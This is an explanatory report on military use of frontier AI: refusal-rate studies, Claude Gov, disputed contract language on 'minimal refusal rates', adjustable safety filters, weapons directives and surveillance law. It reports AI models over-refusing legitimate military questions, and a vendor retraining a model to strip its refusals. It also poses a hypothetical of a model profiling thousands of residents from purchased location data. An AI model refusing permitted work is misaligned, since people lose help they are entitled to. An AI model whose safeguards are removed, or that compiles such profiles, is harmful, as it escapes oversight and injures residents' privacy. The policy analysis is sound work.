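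The veterans chose questions that were likely to cause trouble, so these figures do not show that a soldier using GPT 5.2 would be refused 95% of the time. The researchers also tested public versions of the models, which newer ones have since replaced, rather than the versions on military networks. Every question was legitimate, so a model with no limits would have got a perfect score. A useful military test would include requests that a model ought to refuse, such as help in hiding the killing of prisoners, and would count both the legitimate requests it refused and the improper ones it answered.

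In *ARMOR 2025*, Johns, Jin and colleagues (2026) found far fewer refusals. They gave 21 models 519 multiple-choice questions based on the Pentagon's law of war manual, Marine Corps teaching on the rules of engagement, and the military's ethics regulation. One question described an attack that would probably kill 15 civilians and asked for the main legal constraint on it. No model refused more than 1.7% of the questions. GPT-5 Mini refused none, although it had refused 94.7% of the veterans' questions. DeepSeek R1, which refused least often in EdgeRunner's test, had the second-highest refusal rate in this one.

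The two studies are compatible, because asking which of three rules applies to an attack is very different from asking how to carry one out. Johns and colleagues had also checked their questions by hand to keep out violent content that might set off a safety filter. Some models still refused questions over terms such as "engage" and "hostile intent". Johns and colleagues argue that even rare refusals matter because they cluster around serious decisions, such as when troops may open fire or how they should treat detainees. By their figures, though, wrong answers were a bigger problem. The best models got almost 5% of the questions wrong and the weakest almost 19%, and removing refusals would not fix those errors. The researchers suggest having a separate program check each answer against military law and send doubtful cases to a person.

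EdgeRunner also found that military training does not by itself make a model less likely to refuse. Its own 20B model refused 96.7% of the veterans' questions, almost exactly as many as OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the model it was built from. Because EdgeRunner had the weights, it could alter the model to refuse less. One altered version answered about 70% of the questions and did on average 2% worse on other military tasks. Another answered 93% but did 14% worse. FitzGerald and colleagues conclude that armed forces need models built for them from the start, without training to refuse military questions. They would keep other safety behaviour, such as protecting personal information, where it does not interfere with a mission. Their conclusion suits a company that builds military models, but the loss of accuracy is a real reason not to remove refusals from a finished model.

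### Claude Gov

Anthropic tried to reduce refusals through training with Claude Gov. It announced that the models "refuse less when engaging with classified information", which ordinary Claude may decline to handle. Declining makes sense for a public model, since most members of the public who have a top-secret document are not authorized to have it. Anthropic also trained Claude Gov to do better with intelligence documents, cybersecurity data, and languages and dialects that matter to national security agencies. Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025) cited a person familiar with the product who said the models could run in top-secret environments.

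Anthropic says Claude Gov went through the same safety testing as its other models, but two models can go through the same tests and behave differently. Anthropic's announcement doesn't include a refusal rate for either version, and in it Anthropic doesn't say whether Claude Gov also answers more questions about weapons or targets.

In *A Tale of Three Contracts*, a March 2026 commentary that relies partly on private sources, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that Claude Gov was trained to refuse some requests, that separate classifiers could block or flag requests, and that Anthropic's engineers could monitor what users asked. He said it was not a "helpful-only" model, one trained to do as it is told without the usual safety training. Anthropic, however, told the appeals court that once Claude is supporting military operations through a partner's platform, the company has no access to the model and cannot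 operate any classifiers or other monitoring.

Both accounts could be true if the classifiers keep running on the partner's servers after Anthropic can no longer adjust them, or if the engineers worked on only some installations. Where the accounts conflict, the court filing deserves more weight. Anthropic has an interest in playing down its control, but the filing cites evidence in the case record, and the Pentagon was well placed to contradict it.

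If the filing is right, Claude's trained refusals are the only technical restriction Anthropic can count on after delivery. Palantir or the Pentagon could presumably rewrite the system prompt or relax a filter. Retraining Claude would be much harder for them, because Anthropic says it does not share the weights. Anthropic can train a new version, but it cannot push changes to the one already in use.

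Claude Gov's restrictions do not seem to have caused much trouble. Mowshowitz wrote that nobody had claimed the system refused a request it should have accepted. Amodei told the Pentagon that he knew of no case where Anthropic's usage restrictions had obstructed a military operation, though a company that cannot see how the military uses its model might not hear of one.

### OpenAI and the "minimal refusal rates" clause

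OpenAI claims more control than Anthropic had. When it announced its agreement for classified networks, OpenAI said it kept "full discretion" over its safety stack and was not supplying "guardrails off" models or models without safety training. It said it would run the safety stack itself and could update the classifiers. It also said it was unwilling to remove key safeguards to improve its models' performance on national security work, and that other AI companies had reduced their safeguards.

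However, OpenAI could use its discretion to loosen a filter as well as to keep one. A safety-trained model can still refuse far less often than the public ChatGPT, and OpenAI has not said how often the military version refuses.

In September 2026 The Intercept published evidence that the Pentagon had wanted such a model. The Intercept had sued under the Freedom of Information Act for the Pentagon's AI contracts, asking only for final, signed documents and expressly excluding drafts. One document it received, labelled P00003, was an expanded version of OpenAI's 2025 prototype contract. The required work included testing and refining "OpenAI Mission Models", defined as models that "are designed for national security use cases and have minimal refusal rates". A separate document, which both sides signed on 6 February 2026, indicates that OpenAI agreed to an expanded P00003 that day.

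OpenAI denies that it ever agreed to the phrase. Its spokesperson, Nate Evans, said that the document appeared to be an earlier Pentagon draft and that the Pentagon removed the wording after OpenAI rejected it. But when The Intercept asked the government whether the document was part of the final agreement, a Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon confirmed that it was the signed and executed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer said to disregard the confirmation because the Pentagon needed more time to look into it.

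Trevor Tiedeman, a Pentagon official, then promised The Intercept a full account of the mix-up but stopped replying. Days later the Justice Department lawyer said the document "was not the final version" and the government would send the correct one, but gave no definite date. A Pentagon spokesperson added that the phrase is not in any "active" contract with OpenAI. This claim is narrower than OpenAI's because it would not cover a contract that both sides had signed and later replaced.

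The dispute appears to be unresolved. OpenAI did not give The Intercept the full contract either. OpenAI's explanation is plausible, since agencies do release the wrong file and companies do strike out wording they dislike. But none of the released documents is marked as a draft, and the lawyer confirmed this one when asked directly. The 27 February contract for classified networks has the same heading about Mission Models, but the government blacked out all the text under it.

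Both sides' accounts imply that the Pentagon asked for minimal refusals, because OpenAI says the wording came from the Pentagon, but its meaning is less certain. Khlaaf, of the AI Now Institute, thinks the phrase probably means "little or no safeguards". It could also mean something closer to Claude Gov, which refuses less in a particular kind of work. The document set no figure and did not say which requests the models should stop refusing. The Pentagon could avoid the ambiguity by listing the kinds of question a model must answer and agreeing with the company on test questions for each.

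### Google's adjustable filters

According to a report carried by The Jerusalem Post, Google's agreement for classified networks requires it to help adjust its "AI safety settings and filters at the government's request". This claim has been widely repeated, but The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* traces the account of the deal to one anonymous source who spoke to The Information, and says Google had not confirmed it. Turner described the same term in his public protest, but he may have been relying on the same report.

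Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, reads the term broadly. He says in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) that Google has to remove any technical safeguard that stops the government from doing something lawful. The reported words "settings and filters" could also have a narrower meaning. They describe the parts that engineers can change quickly, and may not oblige Google to retrain Gemini, which might keep refusing requests because of its safety training. Outsiders can't be sure which reading is right without the full text.

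Adjusting restrictions for a government customer is not unusual. Anthropic did it for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but Anthropic could have refused, whereas Google cannot. Google's arrangement does have one small advantage over Claude Gov's, because the Pentagon has to ask for changes. Google's engineers would learn something about what the military wants to do from a request to turn off a particular filter, whereas a customer that can change the filter itself need not tell anyone.

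Bullock thought that OpenAI's contract lacked any such duty, but he warned that OpenAI had published only a small part of it and that other clauses might weaken its assurances. Mowshowitz reports that both sides in Anthropic's negotiations believed that under an "all lawful use" clause, a company could not legally design its safety stack to refuse lawful and otherwise safe requests, though he does not vouch for that view. If it is correct, OpenAI's "full discretion" may in practice give it little more discretion than Google has.

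### Can a model in the cloud direct a weapon?

OpenAI's agreement covers only models running in the cloud, meaning in data centres. OpenAI argues that this rules out fully autonomous weapons, which it says would need the model to run on the weapon itself (edge deployment). The risk of jamming that Barak pointed out gives this argument some support, as does a Google DeepMind researcher's comment to Nolan that models like Gemini are still too large and slow to run inside a drone.

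The argument works for the last few seconds of an attack, but not for the earlier steps of searching the images, deciding what is worth hitting and assigning a weapon to it. A model in a data centre could do all of that and send the result over a link to a much simpler program on the drone, which would steer it to the target. Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* explains that drones of the kind used in Ukraine often divide the work in this way, with a small vision model on a cheap onboard computer and the rest of the processing in the cloud. One such drone, the Bumblebee, can complete an attack without further help once a person has selected the target. If a model in a data centre selected the target instead, the system would be a fully autonomous weapon by Amodei's definition, even though that model ran only in the data centre.

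Jamming makes such a system less reliable but not impossible, because the drone could receive its target before losing the link. A missile battery on the ground could use a cable instead.

Anthropic rejected a similar compromise shortly before OpenAI accepted one. Hvylya, citing The Atlantic, reports that during Anthropic's talks with the Pentagon someone proposed keeping its models in the cloud, where they would prepare intelligence before an operation but make no decisions to kill. Anthropic concluded that the boundary between cloud and edge was "less a wall and more of a gradient". Battlefield drones can now belong to networks that include data centres, and armed forces will want to keep those connections because the most capable models run there. This account comes from an unnamed source familiar with the negotiations, and Anthropic has an interest in making OpenAI's concession look worthless,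 but the technical point is sound.

Besides limiting the model to the cloud, OpenAI uses classifiers that might block an obvious request to choose people to kill. But a source in The Verge, quoted by Transformer, noted that a classifier cannot confirm whether a person reviewed the decision before the strike. The model could produce the same list of coordinates whether an officer will study it or a program will pass it straight to the drones. The cloud-only rule is more useful for keeping the model on servers where OpenAI says it can update the safeguards, which it could not easily do on a thousand drones.

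The rule also covers only the models that OpenAI supplies under this agreement. The company's open model, gpt-oss-20b, is small enough to be considered for edge deployment, and EdgeRunner has already trained a military version that refuses far fewer requests. No public evidence shows that anyone has connected that version to a weapon, and a model that mainly handles text would be a poor choice for steering one. If somebody did use it to pick targets, OpenAI would have no classifier to block that use and no way to switch the model off.

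## What the law forbids and what it leaves open

When a military model refuses few requests, the law is the main remaining limit on how people use it. A contract that allows "all lawful purposes" makes this explicit. But the main American rule on autonomous weapons is a Pentagon policy that the Pentagon can rewrite, and the main surveillance laws were written before anyone could buy a stranger's location data from a broker.

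No US statute generally requires a human to decide on the use of force. Congress has come closest in the defence act for fiscal 2025, where it declared that AI should not weaken the principle that people must act to carry out a president's nuclear decision. But that declaration is a statement of policy and carries no penalty.

### The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons

The Pentagon first issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The revised text, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not define "appropriate". According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on the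 setting. There is some sense in this, since a ship's crew has seconds to stop an incoming missile and may have to let the defences fire automatically, while a drone searching a town for one man usually leaves time for a person to check the image. But without a definition, an official who wants a weapon can also argue that a commander has exercised enough judgment by choosing the area and switching the weapon on.

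The directive does not require a human in the loop. An unnamed Pentagon official claimed in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop", which may be a fair description of practice. The official in charge of the 2023 revision told Breaking Defense (2023) that it did not prohibit any particular weapon. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, had already pointed out that the 2012 version neither banned autonomous weapons nor required a human in the loop.

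The directive defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A weapon is semi-autonomous if it engages only targets that an operator has selected, even if its software finds and ranks the candidates and times the shot. The operator may select a group, such as a particular formation of tanks, but not every tank of a certain model. Just Security describes a hard case in which a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation it spotted 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives. If the drones hunt down the tanks one by one, it is unclear whether the drones are still attacking the group the operator selected or selecting targets themselves.

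Autonomous weapons generally need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and from three before operational use. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering at the first stage and the under secretary for acquisition at the second. Emil Michael, who led the negotiations with Anthropic, is the under secretary for research and engineering, so he is in charge of developing new military technology and also helps decide whether a new weapon leaves enough room for human judgment.

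At the first stage, the three officials examine the design, the test plans and a preliminary legal review. The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or ask for instructions. Before the weapon enters operational use, the officials need results from realistic tests, trained operators, controls they can understand, a completed legal review, and evidence that engineers can quickly reprogram the weapon if it misbehaves. A substantial change to the algorithms or the intended targets can require a new review, so replacing the AI model inside an approved weapon might require one. A working group supports the reviewers, but its members must be federal employees or serving troops, so an AI company's alignment researcher cannot join it. The group could presumably ask her for evidence.

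Several kinds of weapon skip the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons;
- autonomous weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming missiles and other objects while an operator supervises;
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-physical force, such as jamming, against equipment.

The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the review "in cases of urgent military need". The directive sets no time limit on waivers and does not require the Pentagon to publish them. The law of war and the general rule on human judgment still apply to the weapon, but the reviewers no longer have to check it beforehand. Human Rights Watch (2023) urged the Pentagon to limit its use of waivers and to make its reviews transparent.

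The January 2023 directive may soon be replaced. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave Hegseth 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version, so outsiders still have to rely on the 2023 text. Congress may know more, because a 2023 statute requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive.

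Michael Horowitz, who worked on the previous update as a Pentagon official, told NOTUS that he was not very worried about a new one because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. He is probably right about that, but reliability is only part of the question, since a weapon could reliably kill everyone in an area whom its software classifies as a fighter. Horowitz still thinks Congress should pass a law that keeps a human at the centre of decisions on the use of force.

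### Targeting software, cyber operations and the CIA

The directive covers weapons, but frontier models mostly do work that comes before anyone fires one. NOTUS cites reports that Claude helped organise 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. A program that drafts a target list probably does not count as a weapon system, so the directive would not apply to it, even if officers approve the list in seconds. If the Pentagon did treat the program as part of a weapon, the weapon would probably count as semi-autonomous as long as an operator chose the targets. It would have to pass the directive's tests, but the three senior officials would still not review it.

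CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software which combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should itself count as a weapon system. This would close the gap that matters most for language models. The definition would need a careful boundary, because otherwise every program that summarises an intelligence report would need a weapons review. Programs that propose or rank targets would be a sensible place to start.

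The directive does not cover cyber operations, even if an AI agent breaks into an enemy's power grid without human supervision. This may be the most important exemption for frontier models, because they are already good at such work and don't need a drone to do it. The directive also excludes mines and unarmed vehicles, and, as Human Rights Watch noted, it does not bind the Central Intelligence Agency, which has been actively involved in using armed drones.

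### The law of armed conflict and weapons reviews

The law of armed conflict applies to all of these, including any the directive exempts. Attackers must distinguish military targets from civilians. They must not attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage, and they must take feasible precautions, such as checking that a building is what they think it is. These duties come from treaties and custom, and they bind the United States.

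No treaty in force expressly requires a human to make each decision to attack. Some lawyers think the duty to weigh civilian deaths against military advantage implies such a requirement, because the weighing calls for a kind of judgment that software lacks. The United States holds that legal duties fall on people, who may use an autonomous weapon if they can still meet those duties. The United Nations had hoped for a binding treaty against fully autonomous weapons by 2026, but governments still disagree about how to define them, according to Just Security.

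A model can make the duty of precaution easier to meet, since it could search records for schools near a proposed target much faster than an officer could. But it can also repeat an old error and present it as certain. The American strike on the Iranian girls' school reportedly resulted from outdated data that labelled the school as a military site. Whether such a strike is unlawful depends on what the officers could feasibly have checked, so an investigator would have to reconstruct what their software showed them and how long they looked at it.

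Lawyers also review weapons before anyone uses them. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires the countries that have joined it, including Britain and most other NATO members, to examine whether a new weapon would break international law. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but Pentagon policy requires a similar review. The lawyers ask whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether troops can aim it at a military target. These questions suit a bomb better than a general-purpose model, which behaves differently after each update and has uses that nobody listed in advance. Lawyers may never ask these questions about a targeting program if they do not regard it as a weapon.

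### Four surveillance laws

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people from unreasonable searches, and the government usually needs a judge's warrant to search something in which a person reasonably expects privacy. In the 1970s the Supreme Court held that people largely lose this protection for information they give to a bank or telephone company. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court made an exception for the long record of a person's movements held by a mobile phone company. The police in that case had compelled the company to hand over the records, and the Court did not decide whether an agency needs a warrant to buy similar ones.

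The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) governs wiretaps and other electronic surveillance that agencies carry out in the United States for foreign intelligence. The government normally needs an order from a special court that meets in secret. Section 702 of the act, which Congress has to renew every few years, allows agencies to collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. In doing so, agencies also collect messages that Americans send to those foreigners.

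Executive Order 12333, which Ronald Reagan signed in 1981, covers most other intelligence work, especially overseas. When agencies collect, keep or share information about Americans, they must follow procedures that the attorney general has approved, but no court has to authorise the collection. A president can amend the order without asking Congress.

The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 makes it a crime to use the armed forces to enforce civilian law unless the Constitution or Congress authorises it. The Act generally keeps soldiers from searching homes and arresting people, but it restricts analysts who study data much less. A separate statute lets the military give the police relevant information it comes across in normal operations.

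### An example: buying the records of a port city

Suppose a defence intelligence agency buys a year of phone-location and web-browsing records covering a port city with a naval base. It asks a model to profile 5,000 residents whose phones have been near the base, listing each person's home, workplace, religion, politics and money troubles. The agency has a respectable reason, since foreign spies like to recruit people in debt.

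The military already buys such records. In March 2026, the American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy and Technology described the practice in a brief supporting Anthropic in court, *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026). According to the brief, the Defense Intelligence Agency acknowledged that it had bought location data from American smartphones for two and a half years. The agency keeps the data in a separate database, which staff can search with only internal approval. US Special Operations Command bought access to a product that lets a user draw a shape on a map, see the tracked phones inside it, and follow one of them to other places it has been. Military customers also bought data that came from a weather app, dating apps and a popular Muslim prayer app. Five parts of the Pentagon, including the National Security Agency and Cyber Command, bought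 internet traffic records that can show which websites a person visits. The two groups are advocates, but several of these facts come from the agencies' own letters and memos.

| Rule | Buying the records | Having the model profile the residents |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth Amendment | Agencies think they need no warrant; *Carpenter* did not settle it | Unsettled, with no warrant in practice |
| Stored Communications Act | Limits what phone and internet companies can give the government, but not most data brokers | Does not apply |
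| FISA | Does not apply to an ordinary purchase | Does not apply |
| Executive Order 12333 | Requires an authorised intelligence purpose | Limits how the agency searches, keeps and shares the results |
| Posse Comitatus Act | Does not apply | Might apply if troops used the profiles to enforce the law |

Only the executive order sets firm conditions here, and the agency applies them to itself. They do give some protection. Under the Pentagon's procedures, staff may not collect information on Americans solely to monitor activities that the First Amendment protects, such as protest and worship. An officer could not lawfully order a list of people who attend anti-war meetings just to keep watch on them. But the rule depends on the officer's purpose, and profiles compiled to find potential spies will still show who went to the meetings. The procedures also count anything the public can buy as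 publicly available, which makes it easier to collect than information the agency would have to obtain in secret.

None of these rules clearly treats the model's conclusions as a new search. Once the agency lawfully holds both sets of records, it can usually work out, without going to a judge, that a resident is gay, in debt and seeing a psychiatrist. This was true before AI, but the work took much more labour. If an analyst needed four hours for each profile, 5,000 profiles would take 20,000 hours, or about ten people working for a year, and somebody would have asked whether the project was worth it. A model might finish in an afternoon and repeat the exercise every week. It could also attach names to supposedly anonymous phones, since the few places where a phone is regularly located are often enough to identify its owner. If the model were wrong about 2% of the residents, 100 people would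 come under suspicion by mistake, and most of them would never find out.

Intelligence officials have also recognised the problem. According to a 2022 report for the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, quoted by ACLU and CDT, the government would never have been allowed to make billions of people carry tracking devices, yet smartphones have had that effect. Michael Morell, a former deputy director of the CIA, said that if agencies had gathered commercially available data by traditional methods, "you'd keep it in a safe".

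OpenAI says the Pentagon made clear in their talks that it considers mass domestic surveillance illegal and was not planning any. That assurance may be sincere without ruling out the port city case, because officials may not regard analysing purchased data as surveillance. OpenAI evidently saw this risk, since it had its contract amended to mention such data.

### Who decides that a use is lawful

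A lawyer inside the Pentagon usually gives the first legal opinion. Uniformed lawyers advise commanders on strikes, agency lawyers advise on surveillance, and the department's general counsel coordinates the legal reviews of autonomous weapons. The commander or agency head makes the decision. Many of the lawyers are conscientious and some say no, but they work for the people whose plans they review. In February 2025 Hegseth dismissed the top uniformed lawyers of the Army and the Air Force, which probably made others less willing to object.

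The June memorandum makes commanders and agency heads responsible for respecting civil liberties when they use AI. Nguyen and Horowitz note in a Council on Foreign Relations commentary that this places accountability in the chain of command rather than with outside regulators. The memorandum also forbids "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", but this adds little because it doesn't define what is unlawful. The privacy group EPIC calls the memorandum's language on rights "lip service" in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026).

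That criticism is stronger because the June memorandum rescinded President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI and national security, along with its "associated guidance". That guidance presumably includes the framework that came with Biden's memorandum, which banned specific uses of AI, including tracking people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights. If so, officials now have to work out from the general law whether such tracking is allowed.

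Inspectors general can investigate abuses and read classified files. But the defence secretary can, on national security grounds, stop the Pentagon's inspector general from pursuing a case, as long as he informs Congress. Congress's armed services and intelligence committees receive classified briefings and control the budget, and under a 2024 law they get regular reports on the autonomous weapons the Pentagon has approved or deployed. Their members normally cannot tell the public what they learn, and they depend heavily on what officials choose to show them. Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth to ask what was going into the new version of Directive 3000.09, and had received no answer when he spoke to NOTUS the following week.

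Courts rarely get to rule on such matters. A person who wants to challenge secret surveillance must show that it affected her, and the secrecy usually prevents that. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court ruled that lawyers, journalists and activists could not sue because they could not show that the government was about to intercept their communications. In 2021, an appeals court ended the Wikimedia Foundation's case against the National Security Agency after the government invoked state secrets. Judges are even more reluctant to second-guess a wartime strike. The final clause of the June memorandum also bars citizens from suing over a breach.

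An AI company that has agreed to all lawful uses will have difficulty finding out whether a particular use was lawful, because in most cases the only people with both the facts and the authority to answer work for its customer.

### What Congress did in 2026

Congress has passed some rules on how the Pentagon manages AI. The defence act for fiscal 2026 had nearly two dozen AI provisions, according to LawAI. They set up a steering committee of senior officials on advanced AI and ordered a standard method for assessing the models the Pentagon uses. But in April 2026, when Google signed its classified agreement, Axios judged that Congress was "far from passing" limits on military use. One advocacy group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, was then asking for a "five-second rule", which would give the human operator of an AI weapon at least five seconds to think. That might be long enough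 to see that a tank is really a bus, but not to find out whether a building stopped being a barracks last year.

Things moved faster in June, when several senators, nearly all of them Democrats, introduced bills on autonomous weapons and military AI. On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee put much of this material into its draft of the defence act for fiscal 2027, with the agreement of its Republican majority. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, gives the most detailed account of the draft. It would have:

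- turned the directive's review procedure into law, so that no official could abolish it by rewriting a policy;
- required human supervision of autonomous weapons, with a way to stop an attack and take manual control;
- made the Pentagon keep records of how a weapon selected its targets, and a central file of failures and near misses;
- banned AI from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

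The records might be the most useful of these, because without them investigators of a bad strike have little evidence beyond the memories of the people involved.

The committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons. It did not adopt a proposal by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand to keep AI out of nuclear targeting as well. The draft bill combines the directive's old phrase about human judgment with a newer one, "ultimate human responsibility", which Senator Mark Kelly had championed (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). NOTUS noted that the bill does not specify what human judgment would look like. The bill's list of required controls makes the phrase more specific than the directive does, but the bill would leave much of the checking to the Pentagon's operational test office, whose budget the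 Pentagon had proposed to cut by two-thirds.

The Senate draft would stop the military from using AI to track constitutionally protected groups or individuals in the United States, but Liang found its surveillance protections less specific than those in the rival Democratic bills. The most direct attempt to close the purchased-data gap came in April 2024, when the House passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act. It would have stopped intelligence and law-enforcement agencies from buying records for which they would otherwise need a court order, but the Senate did not take it up. The objection to such a law is that foreign governments and private investigators could still buy data that American agencies could not. This is a good reason to restrict the brokers as well, rather than to let the government buy whatever they sell.

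The House's version of the defence act deferred more to the Pentagon. The House Armed Services Committee proposed a programme for reporting AI incidents and told the Pentagon to update its own policy on autonomous systems. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reported that the full House had passed its bill by mid-October, while the Senate's was still a committee draft. Senators from both parties also introduced a separate bill that month. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) reported that it would create reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors.

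Smith (2026) reported in *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA* that the House Armed Services Committee released the final version of the defence act on 8 December for both chambers to vote on. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) has hundreds of sections, including one on autonomy in unmanned ships. The June drafts are good evidence of what had support in Congress, but negotiators often drop or weaken such provisions, so whether the Pentagon's standard of human judgment becomes law depends on the final wording.

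### Britain, the European Union and NATO

The British Ministry of Defence has had detailed rules on AI, called JSP 936, since November 2024. Each major defence organisation must appoint a senior officer for responsible AI, and project teams must assess ethical risks before and during a system's use. The rules bind the ministry's staff as any internal instruction does, but they are not an act of Parliament. The ministry can change them, and it does most of the checking itself. Britain has a firmer legal duty under Article 36 to review new weapons, and the ministry's own lawyers carry out these reviews. The government has said it has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop any.

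The European Union's AI Act is binding law and carries penalties, but it does not apply to AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Each member state is responsible for its own military use, and no EU regulator checks it. If a police force later uses an army's system for ordinary police work, the act applies to that use.

NATO adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021, covering lawfulness, accountability, explainability, reliability, human control over systems that behave in unintended ways, and the reduction of bias. The principles are political commitments, and the review board of member state representatives that helps put them into practice cannot punish a country that ignores them. NATO also has to apply the principles to itself, because its military command bought a version of Palantir's Maven in 2025.

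## How the contracts write the limits down

There are large gaps in the law, so an AI company that wants to restrict how its model is used where the law doesn't has to write its own limits into the contract. Since January 2026 the Pentagon's policy has been to refuse such limits. The order *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (2026), which Hegseth signed on 9 January, gave officials 180 days, until early July, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. According to Defense One (2026), the phrase means that a use of AI need only meet the legal standard for force in general.

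The order also directs the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". In *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026), Jessica Tillipman, who teaches government procurement law at George Washington University, reads these words as covering technical restrictions, such as a model's trained refusals, as well as contract terms. The rest of the order supports her reading. Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" and created a "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement Congress has not made law.

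The Pentagon had already asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions the previous autumn, and the order made that demand a rule for all suppliers. Fortune (2026) reported that the Pentagon also wanted the restrictions taken out of Anthropic's existing contract, so the company could not keep its old terms and decline new work. Civilian agencies may adopt similar rules. According to Tillipman, the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the federal government, has proposed a clause that would stop AI systems from refusing to produce data or analysis because of a supplier's "discretionary policies".

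Limits on use are ordinary in government contracts. Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026), also by Tillipman, explains that when an agency buys commercial software in the usual way, it starts from the seller's standard terms, including the rules on acceptable use. The agency can ask for broader rights, but the seller may refuse or charge more. An agency that adds an AI assistant to its office software generally gets the terms of the existing licence. The Pentagon can negotiate different terms, and the January order directs its officials to do so every time.

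### The case against a vendor's limits

The Pentagon argues that an elected government, not a company that sells it software, should decide what the military may do. When Anthropic sued, the White House spokesperson Liz Huston accused the company of "dictating how the greatest and most powerful military in the world operates", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sues US Government Over Supply Chain Risk Label*. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argued that federal law already prohibits mass surveillance of citizens and Pentagon policy already restricts autonomous weapons, so Anthropic was asking for a veto on top of the existing rules. This overstates how much the existing rules prohibit, because they let an agency buy and analyse the records of a whole city.

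A better argument, which doesn't depend on the law being adequate, is that voters can remove a president and Congress can cut a budget, but neither can remove the chief executive of an AI company. Commanders also need to know before an operation what their software will do, which would be harder if several suppliers had different rules. Some of the Pentagon's critics accept part of this. Khlaaf, who thinks the models are unfit for critical military use, told The Intercept that decisions about targeting and guardrails in war are ultimately a state's obligation, and that it is worrying to see private corporations make them. Amodei agrees that the Pentagon makes military decisions and says Anthropic never objected to a particular operation.

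A company that won't sell its model for one purpose has not decided whether the military may pursue that purpose, because the Pentagon can buy from someone else. The company may also know something about its model that the customer doesn't. Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) states that the company has never tested Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or for mass surveillance of Americans. A company would be right to refuse such uses until someone had tested the model for them, even if the law allowed them.

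Because Congress has mostly not acted, "any lawful use" in practice leaves the decision to the Pentagon's own lawyers rather than to voters. The Cato Institute notes that the judge who heard Anthropic's case in California also declined to define the limits, writing that the extent of "all lawful uses" was among the questions "not for this Court to answer in this litigation". The Pentagon's argument is strongest on the conduct of war, where it has the expertise and carries the responsibility. It is much weaker on the surveillance of Americans, because the officials who want the power would also be deciding how far it goes.

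### The known terms compared

No complete contract for classified use is public, though OpenAI has published excerpts from its own. The Intercept sued over the Pentagon's AI contracts with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, and obtained the four prototype agreements of 2025 and some later amendments, many of them heavily redacted. The documents are on the group's website. OpenAI's is the only contract among them for the classified networks. The rest of what outsiders know comes from court filings, officials and anonymous sources.

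| Terms | Permitted uses | Limits | Who interprets them | After a breach | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, original | Uses within its policy for Pentagon customers | No lethal autonomous warfare, no mass surveillance of Americans | Unclear, though Anthropic wrote the policy | Not public | Reported, and described in Anthropic's court filings |
| Anthropic, offered in early 2026 | All lawful uses | Human oversight and an off switch, "as appropriate" | The Pentagon | Not public | Reported |
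| OpenAI, 28 February | All lawful purposes | Human control of weapons where existing rules require it; no "unconstrained monitoring" | The Pentagon, at least at first | OpenAI says it could terminate | Published excerpt; the lawsuit also produced a redacted amendment |
| OpenAI, 2 March additions | As before | No intentional domestic surveillance, including with purchased data | As before | As before | Published excerpt |
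| Google | Any lawful government purpose | None known to be binding | The Pentagon | No right to "control or veto" lawful decisions; other rights not public | Reported |
| xAI | Lawful operational use, under the May agreement | None known | Presumably the Pentagon | Not public | Pentagon announcement and press reports |

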